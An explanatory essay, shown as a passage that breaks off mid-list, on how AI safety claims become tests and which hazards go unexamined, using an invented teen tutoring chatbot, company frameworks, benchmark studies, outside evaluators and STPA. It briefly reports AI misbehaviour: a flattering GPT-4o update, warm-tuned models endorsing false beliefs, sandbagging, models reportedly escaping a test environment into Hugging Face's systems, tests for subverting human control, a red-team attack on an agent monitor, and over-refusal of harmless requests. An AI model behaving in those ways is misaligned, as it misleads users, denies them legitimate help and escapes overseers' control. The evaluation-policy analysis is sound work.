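# Choosing which AI safety claims get tested, and which hazards go unexamined

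## From a safety claim to a test, and where hazards drop out

Safety evaluation means testing AI systems for behaviour that could harm people. Developers test their own systems, and government institutes, independent firms and academics run further tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped write, companies and governments base model release decisions partly on the results. But someone has to decide beforehand which harms to look for, and however good the tests are, the results will not cover a harm that nobody looked for.

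Safety engineers met this problem in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### From a loss to a decision

The starting point is a *loss*, an outcome that the people affected will not accept, such as an injury, a death or the exposure of private data. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a hazard-finding method, asks the people with a stake in a system to name the losses before any analysis begins. Managers, regulators or customers may draw up the list, and they should write down any loss they deliberately leave out.

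A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when circumstances are bad enough. In one of the handbook's examples, a nuclear power station, whether people nearby die depends on a release of radioactive material, the wind and the distance to the nearest town. Engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the town, but they can prevent the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. Other documents use the word more loosely. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, which would include an ordinary flight. Leveson and Thomas explicitly exclude flight because a hazard must be something the designers want to prevent.

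A *safety claim* is a statement about how the system avoids a hazard, worded so that it could turn out to be false. "The system is safe" does not qualify, because nobody could say which observation would refute it. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the top-level claim is that a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. This claim could be false, but it is far too broad for one test, so the example breaks it into smaller claims, with evidence supporting those at the lowest level. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case. Tests supply only part of the evidence for one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies tests and user studies as empirical evidence, and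 has separate categories for comparisons and for explanations of how a model produces its behaviour.

An *evaluation* is any planned test of a system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, so that testers can compare scores across models.

Suppose a company builds a tutoring chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17. It remembers past sessions, so it can resume on Thursday where a pupil got stuck on Monday. A filter checks each message separately for signs of danger. If it finds any, the system alerts the school counsellor. The table shows one chain for this chatbot, with made-up figures.

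| Step | The invented tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|
| Loss | A pupil comes to serious harm that an adult could have prevented. |
| Hazard | A pupil has told the chatbot about a danger, and no responsible adult knows. |
| Safety claim | When a pupil discloses danger, the counsellor receives an alert within five minutes at least 95 times in 100. |
| Evaluation | Counsellors write 400 conversations in the language of teenagers. In 200 of them the pupil discloses danger. The other 200 are harmless, and some are about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*. Each conversation runs on a new account. The company fixes the pass mark beforehand: at most three missed alerts and ten false ones. |
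| Result | Three missed alerts and six false ones, which is a pass. |
| Decision | The school opens the chatbot to one year group for a term. |

Three misses in 200 is 1.5 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be about 4 per cent, which is still within the 5 per cent that the claim allows. Somebody had to judge that missing one pupil in twenty is tolerable, and no test can show whether that judgement is right. How much evidence is enough also depends on the decision at the end of the chain. RobotCorp's managers are deciding whether to fund more work, so the safety case is only an argument that the company could make a case for release later, once it has put certain controls in place and gathered the evidence.

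Each row of the table is a choice among several and doesn't necessarily follow from the row above. The same loss could suggest a dozen hazards, and each hazard could suggest several claims. The hazards that the company has written down make up its *hazard list*, and *coverage* is the share of that list that at least one adequate test reaches. If the list holds 12 hazards and the tests reach 9, coverage is 75 per cent. If a parent then points out three more hazards, coverage falls to 60 per cent even though the tests are the same, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without its list.

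### Where hazards drop out

Hazards go missing at four points along the way, and the invented chatbot has an example of each.

Some hazards go untested because nobody identified them. For example, the chatbot opens each session by mentioning the last one. If two sisters share a tablet at home, it may ask the younger one how she is coping with something the elder confided. The company's list of hazards grew out of worries about harmful content, and nobody considered who would be using the tablet. If the company expanded its alert test from 400 conversations to 40,000, it would learn a great deal about missed alerts but still wouldn't discover the problem with shared tablets. It needs to search for hazards through a structured analysis such as STPA, conversations with pupils and counsellors, or a review of what has gone wrong with similar products.

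Teams list other hazards but never select them for testing. At an early meeting, someone at the invented company pointed out that lonely pupils might rely on the chatbot in place of friends. Measuring that would take months and no benchmark existed, so the team moved on. Searching harder for hazards would not help here, because the team already knows about this one. It lacks a defensible way to rank its hazards (engineers often use a scoring method, FMEA), money for the slow tests, and a written reason for its choice that an outsider could challenge.

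The company did select the danger to pupils, but its test missed part of that danger because every test conversation ran on a new account with an empty memory. A pupil might mention skipping lunch on Monday, sleeping badly on Wednesday and giving away a guitar on Friday. No single message looks alarming, so the filter raises no alert, and a test made of single sessions cannot show this failure. Running another thousand such sessions would not reveal it either. The company needs a test with histories that stretch over weeks.

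Finally, testers may find a hazard that nobody acts on. During the trial, one tester notices that alerts sent on a Friday evening go unread until Monday morning, and she records this in an appendix. Nobody is responsible for fixing it, and the launch goes ahead. Further testing would only confirm a problem the company has already documented. The remedy is to give a named person the authority to delay the launch.

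After an accident, an outsider might describe all of these as "inadequate testing", but the paperwork would differ a good deal. An auditor would find the weekend alerts recorded as a problem and, worse, a passing test result that covered the pupil who gave away the guitar. Meeting minutes would show that the team had thought about lonely pupils. No document would mention the tablet, which is why unidentified hazards are the hardest of the four to audit.

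### What a pass says about other hazards

Passing a test for one hazard is evidence about another only if the two hazards are connected. Whether they are is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for shared abilities behind the scores of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. If models had one general "safety ability", a single factor would explain most of the differences between them. One factor explained 47 per cent of the differences and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77 per cent. The correlation between strictness in refusing harmful requests and truthfulness was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Knowing that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon therefore barely helps predict whether it will tell a pupil the truth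 about history.

Passing one safety test sometimes gives information about another. Refusal strictness, for example, correlated at 0.65 with a factor for contextual harm. Other results were negatively correlated. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on one that checks whether a model will answer harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. If a company trained the invented chatbot to pass a strict refusal test, the chatbot might also turn away a pupil asking how to help a friend who self-harms.

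Safety scores for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, are similarly scattered. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. R-Judge asks a model to judge records of what agents did. The two measures had a correlation of 0.02 across the 18 models, but the estimate is unstable with so few models, and leaving out a single developer could move it anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.

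Benchmarks can use the same label for a hazard and still rank models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open-source models on five popular safety benchmarks. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud and adult content but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. For a chatbot that stores teenagers' confidences, a good score on one privacy benchmark may not even predict a good score on another.

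All of these studies compare hazards that already have benchmarks. A hazard that nobody has named cannot be included in their correlations, so nobody can calculate how well passing the existing benchmarks predicts safety from it. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, calls existing evaluations spot checks. It says that finding nothing is some evidence that nothing is there, but is conclusive only when testers have exhausted the options or have other strong arguments. That seems right, and testers have not tried any of the options for an unnamed hazard.

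### Bad measurement is a separate fault

The tests discussed so far worked, but tests often do not. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which benchmarks' scores were correlated. One benchmark, BBQ, tests social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy did match their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

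R-Judge has a fault that anyone can check with arithmetic. Its headline score, F1, combines two numbers: the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) and the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). Of its 571 records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

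Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 real models with usable answers scored lower than that. The invented chatbot's test includes 200 harmless conversations for the same reason. A filter that flagged every message would miss no pupil in danger, but the counsellor would soon stop reading the alerts.

Better items and scoring rules can fix faults like these, but they don't add hazards to the list. We would learn nothing about the shared tablet from even a flawless replacement for BBQ. A faulty test can, however, also leave a listed hazard unexamined. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report with a new commercial model. If it mostly measures reasoning, those companies chose to test for bias but did not adequately test for it. The definition of coverage includes the word "adequate" to exclude such tests.

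### The "evaluation gap"

The most prominent term, "evaluation gap", covers both problems. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues define it narrowly, as the failure of test performance before release to reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Their chapter on technical challenges uses the term for three limitations. Many benchmarks fail to measure the capability in question, benchmark scores do not predict behaviour in use, and testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure.

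The first of these is construct validity. The last comes closest to a missing hazard, but its example is a trick in which users get around a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Harmful requests were an obvious subject for testing. The trick exposed a wording that safety training had not covered, rather than a hazard that nobody had thought of.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. This can be read as a failure of the benchmarks to predict behaviour, or as a hazard they did not test for, in which a friendly manner makes the system agree with people's mistakes. The second reading is more useful to a company building a friendly tutor for teenagers, because it gives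 the company something to add to its list.

Earlier work used "evaluation gap" in other senses. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) used it for the distance between the wide range of concerns that ought to matter in an application and the narrow range that researchers test. The 200 conference papers it reviewed relied on the same few accuracy-like measures and contained no fairness analyses. This is close to the problem of hazards that nobody selected for testing. Apollo Research used the phrase to mean that evaluations were too few and not good enough.

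How people define the evaluation gap affects what they propose to do about it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, takes the phrase from Bengio and colleagues and uses it mainly to mean that tests fail to anticipate real-world performance. Most of its steps are therefore about how to test: at more stages of a system's life, with qualified examiners, and with standards that work across borders. Only the last step, on gathering views from industry, government, academia and civil society, deals directly with whether the tests address the right things.

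*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It treats missing definitions of acceptable harm and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps. Independent verification alone would leave the invented school exposed. An inspector with full access could rerun the 400 conversations and fully confirm the claim about alerts without anyone mentioning the tablet.

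## Who decides what is tested, and on what grounds

The company behind the invented tutoring chatbot drew up its own hazard list. But such a company would normally build on another firm's large language model, and other people would already have decided what to test that model for. The model's developer makes most of these decisions, through a published safety framework and a review before each launch. Regulators can make tests for certain risks compulsory. Benchmark authors supply ready-made tests for some hazards, which makes those hazards much easier to select than the rest. Outside evaluators sometimes find things the developer missed, but the developer has to agree to the terms they work on.

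### What developers track

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company watches for in its new models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up the development of more capable AI). A model that reaches a threshold in any of these areas needs stronger safeguards.

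The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must meet all five criteria to join OpenAI's tracked list: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The harm to lonely pupils who rely on the invented chatbot in place of friends would fail several of these, because it reaches them one at a time, it builds over months, and a parent or teacher can often still do something about it.

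Unlike the other criteria, the requirement that a risk be measurable has nothing to do with how bad the risk is. A danger could be likely and enormous and still stay off the tracked list because nobody knows how to test for it. The requirement has a practical purpose, since a company can't hold back a launch at a threshold if it can't tell whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI also keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that could be severe but do not yet meet the criteria. These include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological risks, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The company is developing tests for them. This list is a sensible place for a hazard nobody can measure yet, but someone has to identify the hazard first. The 2023 beta version of the framework went further on paper, describing a dedicated workstream for finding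 "unknown unknowns".

Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew up somewhat different lists. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic kept hacking ability under review without a formal threshold. Google DeepMind identified ways a model might cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum ability a model would need to contribute. Its September 2025 list covered the same weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory section on models that might undermine human control. Both companies have since revised their documents. All three lists start from catastrophic harm, so a hazard that could never cause a catastrophe is unlikely to be included.

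Launch reviews also cover ordinary product problems outside a company's framework, but the same people choose what goes into them. In April 2025, OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, after a launch review that included no specific test for flattery.

Developers can also change the list whenever they like. OpenAI was still applying its framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. Who does the assessing inside OpenAI is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

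### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The category's top threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The criteria they most likely fail are severity and irreversibility. Propaganda usually shifts many people slightly, and it is hard to identify a moment when it gravely harms thousands of them. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

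These measures have some effect, but they work differently from a threshold, which requires the company to measure an ability before release and can stop the launch. Campaign rules and misuse investigations deal with what customers do, and an investigation normally can't begin until the misuse has. The Model Spec shapes the model itself, and a tester could check the model against it, but the framework no longer requires anyone to measure how persuasive the model is.

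Fortune (2025) reported that some critics criticized the removal of persuasion from the framework, while others commended OpenAI for publishing the update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole but did not think this excused OpenAI. He put the argument to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and the reply described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and suggested making persuasion at least a research category. A language model's opinion isn't much evidence, but the suggestion is good, since OpenAI had just created a list for risks that fall short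 of its criteria for tracking. Leaving persuasion off the tracked list is defensible if it doesn't meet those criteria, but leaving it off both lists is harder to justify, unless OpenAI believes that persuasion could never cause severe harm. Only 16 months earlier, OpenAI had written a threshold for severe harm from persuasion.

Before OpenAI removed persuasion, Anthropic had left it out of its own commitments, saying that researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months after OpenAI's removal. A buyer comparing the three companies' safety results would need to read their frameworks to learn that they had treated the same risk in three different ways within a year.

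### What regulators can require

The European Union took the decision partly out of the companies' hands. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, which applies to makers of the most capable models, signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

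- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

Signatories must also look for other risks in a structured way. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on incidents and what they know of similar models, and then work out which are systemic. Simon Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), found that the frameworks developers had published by that June described no structured way of identifying hazards. The Code was published a month later, so the finding may no longer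 describe what the companies do. Outsiders may not be able to see any difference, because developers send the full paperwork to the EU's AI Office and need not publish all of it.

Regulators also keep hazards off the list, mainly through definitions. A risk counts as systemic under the AI Act only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bias in hiring or lending can meet those conditions in principle, but a developer has to argue that it does. A November 2024 draft of the Code named large-scale discrimination as a separate systemic risk. In the final text, it is not among the risks that every signatory must assess, and each developer decides whether to include it.

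None of this would help much with the invented chatbot. The Code covers the maker of the underlying model, and that company can't know that two sisters share a tablet or that a school counsellor doesn't read alerts at weekends. Those hazards come from the product and the people around it, so the tutoring company has to find them itself.

### How benchmark authors shape the list

Benchmark authors have a good deal of influence over what gets tested, though they can't require anyone to run a test. Once someone has published a dataset and scoring rule for a hazard, a company can test for it in an afternoon and compare itself with its rivals. If no test exists, the company must invent one and defend it. This convenience is probably why so many launch reports include BBQ, the social-bias benchmark that partly measures reasoning.

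Whether a hazard gets tested also depends on what kind of hazard it is. Benchmarks suit harms that show up in a single answer to a fixed question, such as an insult or a recipe for a poison. They can't measure the water a data centre consumes, and they can't easily capture a friendship that develops between a teenager and a chatbot over a school term. The Bench-2-CoP study mapped benchmark questions onto the EU's list of risks and found no questions on some abilities, including evading human oversight.

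In interviews for the study discussed next, developers described the same pull. One said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the "fairly nebulous" alternatives, and another said that designing a new way of testing takes a lot of time. If benchmark authors chose different subjects, the companies' lists would probably change too, even if the companies' views about what matters stayed the same.

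### What developers report about social harms

The most detailed evidence on what developers leave out comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from the developers, and 20 covered both a developer's own models and other people's. In September 2025, the researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers.

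The researchers scored each source on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for this", 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them. For environmental impact and financial costs, the researchers adjusted the scale to give credit for figures on hardware and resources.

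First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for provider, country and year, the odds of a higher score were at least nine times lower for first-party reports on each of the seven subjects.

Some of the gap comes from how each kind of source entered the sample. A developer's report was included because a model had come out, and it scored 0 on every subject it skipped. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for work on these subjects, so a paper that ignored privacy was unlikely to turn up in a search for privacy. The first-party scores are low even without the comparison, though, and they vary a lot between companies. These are the averages that Reuel and colleagues give for the release reports of four large developers.

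| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
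| All seven | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Labour conditions appeared in only about 8 per cent of first-party reports. Third parties mostly left them out too, because they would need the company to tell them who did the work and on what terms.

Reporting also got worse over time. The average for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the trend for bias is uneven. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next, the highest since early 2023. That last quarter included only 11 models, so it is too early to call the rise a recovery.

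The interviews help explain the pattern. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies preferred to report nothing. Sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company, and corporate risk managers already know how to think about that kind of risk. Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff and good methods, and one said that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes its emissions hard to work out.

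Reuel and colleagues distinguish between subjects that are hard to measure, such as privacy and labour, and subjects that companies have chosen to drop. Environmental impact is the clearest example of the second kind, because the same companies used to report it. Ten interviews can't show how common commercial and political motives are among developers, and hardly any interviewees came from outside Europe and North America. Still, the developers' admissions of these motives are easier to believe because they are unflattering.

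The study measured what companies reported about their tests, so a company that scored 0 on privacy may have run a dozen privacy tests and published none of them. A company that scored 3 may have clearly described a bad test, because the researchers did not judge whether the tests were sound. They also excluded joint reports with evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, because those cover fields outside the study's seven subjects, such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore score near zero and still test extensively for biological weapons risks. The study also did not cover finished products or effects that depend on how people use them, such as lost trust. Its seven subjects leave out other hazards too, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

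### Outside evaluators and the terms they accept

Outside evaluators can add to the list of what gets tested by finding new problems. In March 2026, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first *embedded assessment* of a leading developer's internal systems. Outsiders doing such an assessment have access to a company's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

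Until then, most outside evaluators had tested models through the kind of interface paying customers use, which limits what they can notice. An outsider who chatted with the invented tutor for long enough might discover that it misses warning signs spread over a week, but would never learn about the unread alerts in the school's inbox.

Developers have largely decided for themselves whether outsiders evaluate their models. According to the company frameworks quoted by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible". Lawmakers have begun to set firmer rules. The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the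 law, which requires developers to publish a framework, so the audit might not cover a hazard that the framework omits.

Evaluators have also had to negotiate over what they may publish. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the possible misuse of an open model. OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. The passage described OpenAI's response to a request for clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. METR (2025) made the cut, disclosed it, and did not change its conclusions. An evaluator with a narrow remit can still be critical within it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, although this was a risk Anthropic had already chosen to consider.

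Both companies announced wider access in autumn 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Сизов (2026) reports the main terms of the METR arrangement in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

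OpenAI had meanwhile published its own priorities for outside assessors. They include checking the company's safety cases and attacking its safeguards, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. OpenAI wrote that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed". In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four organisations, each with its own subject:

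- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess, one of which is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". It is a proper safety claim, since a single log could refute it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It chooses its own priorities within that run.
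- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

Transluce's assignment bears most directly on who chooses the tests, because its team will look at the scope of OpenAI's tests as well as their quality. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions. The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

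Many safety researchers objected that the assessors' access fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access was very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

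The objection about employees and messages seems to me the most serious. An assessor who has the model and the test results can find faults in the chosen tests, but to learn that a team discussed a hazard and then dropped it, the assessor needs to talk to employees or read their messages. Von Arx made a similar point about employees: "They tell you what you're missing." Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something was left out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal.

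### Severe harms or present ones

OpenAI's first four assessments all concern the training and internal use of models. None is designed to study bias, privacy or how chatbots affect lonely people. Whether that is a mistake depends on what safety testing is for, which people have long disagreed about.

People who want to concentrate on rare and catastrophic harms have a strong argument, which is that these harms can't be undone. Waiting for incidents to reveal a hazard is tolerable when a company can apologise for a biased answer and retrain the model, but terrible when the hazard is an engineered virus that nobody can recall. Skilled testers are also scarce, and a launch review with 300 items would probably turn into form-filling. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 framework that it wanted to "go deep" on a few categories for this sort of reason. Severe risks are also no longer only hypothetical. Charnock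 and colleagues focus on companies' internal use of AI partly because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Reuel and colleagues argue for testing for social harms. A model can do well on tests of ability and still spread stereotypes, leak private information or depend on badly treated workers. Leaving these harms out of testing makes releasing the model look less risky than it is, and regulators and the public then lack the information they need to decide whether to use it. Many of these harms are already happening, so researchers can study real cases.

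Arithmetic alone cannot settle which hazard a company should test first, as a rough example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. Another seriously harms, but does not kill, one in every 100,000 of a chatbot's billion users each year, or 10,000 people. The choice depends on how many serious harms count as much as a death, and on whether a catastrophe deserves extra weight because nobody can undo it. It also depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which in practice is often a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

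I think the argument for a short list is convincing for deciding what should automatically stop a launch, but much weaker as a reason not to test for something at all or not to publish the result. A bias test doesn't need the same people as a test for help with biological weapons, and it usually costs far less. Companies stopped reporting their emissions because the figures were embarrassing and nobody required them, and the interviews don't suggest they did so to spend more time on pandemics. Outside researchers can make up for some of the missing information by running their own bias tests, but they can't do the same for energy use or content moderators' pay because only the developer and its suppliers have the records.

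## Finding hazards with STPA

The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to look for risks in a structured way. One procedure for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aircraft and car makers already use. Nancy Leveson of MIT and John Thomas wrote its handbook. Analysts mostly draw a diagram and fill in tables, which gives them a list of ways the system could do harm, detailed enough to turn into tests.

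### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Car ferries off the coast of Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven off them. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car does on a ferry. Leveson and Thomas tell this story, in which no part of the car failed and the device did what its makers intended.

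NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software engineers had decided to start the program early to spread the load on the processor. The program therefore mistook the legs unfolding for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

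With older methods such as FMEA, analysts divide a system into parts and examine how each could fail. This works well if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately. Leveson and Thomas argue that in systems full of software, the parts often don't. Both treat safety as something people and programs have to keep under control across the whole system, so analysts using their method, STPA, look for missing or mistaken control as well as broken parts.

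The invented tutoring chatbot has this kind of problem. The filter correctly finds nothing alarming in any single message, and the memory correctly stores every message, but no adult hears about the pupil who gave away the guitar. Engineers could test each part separately for a year and find nothing wrong.

### Step one: losses and hazards

The analysis starts with the losses. Suppose the tutoring company's managers and the head of the school agree on three:

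- L1: A pupil comes to serious harm that an adult could have prevented.
- L2: A pupil's private information reaches someone who should not have it.
- L3: A pupil falls behind at school.

They then write down the hazards, with the losses that each could lead to:

- H1: A pupil has told the chatbot about a danger, and no responsible adult knows (L1).
- H2: The chatbot reveals one pupil's confidences to another person (L2).
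- H3: A pupil relies on the chatbot in place of other people (L1, L3).
- H4: The chatbot teaches a pupil something false (L3).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. They advise against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because it leaves unclear what to prevent. They also warn against confusing hazards with their causes. "The counsellor does not read her email" is a cause of H1. If the company listed it as the hazard, the analysts might fix the email and overlook other ways a pupil's message could fail to reach an adult.

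Everything later in the analysis traces back to the losses, so leaving one out can also leave out all the analysis that would have followed from it. No pupils attended the company's meeting. A 15-year-old might have added a fourth loss, that a pupil no longer controls who knows a secret. Suppose a boy tells the chatbot that he is gay and afraid of his father. The filter alerts the counsellor, and she phones his home. The adults who wrote L2 would probably count the counsellor and the parents as people who should know, so their analysis would treat this as a success.

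Research on real AI systems hints at the same difficulty. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three of them:

- a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
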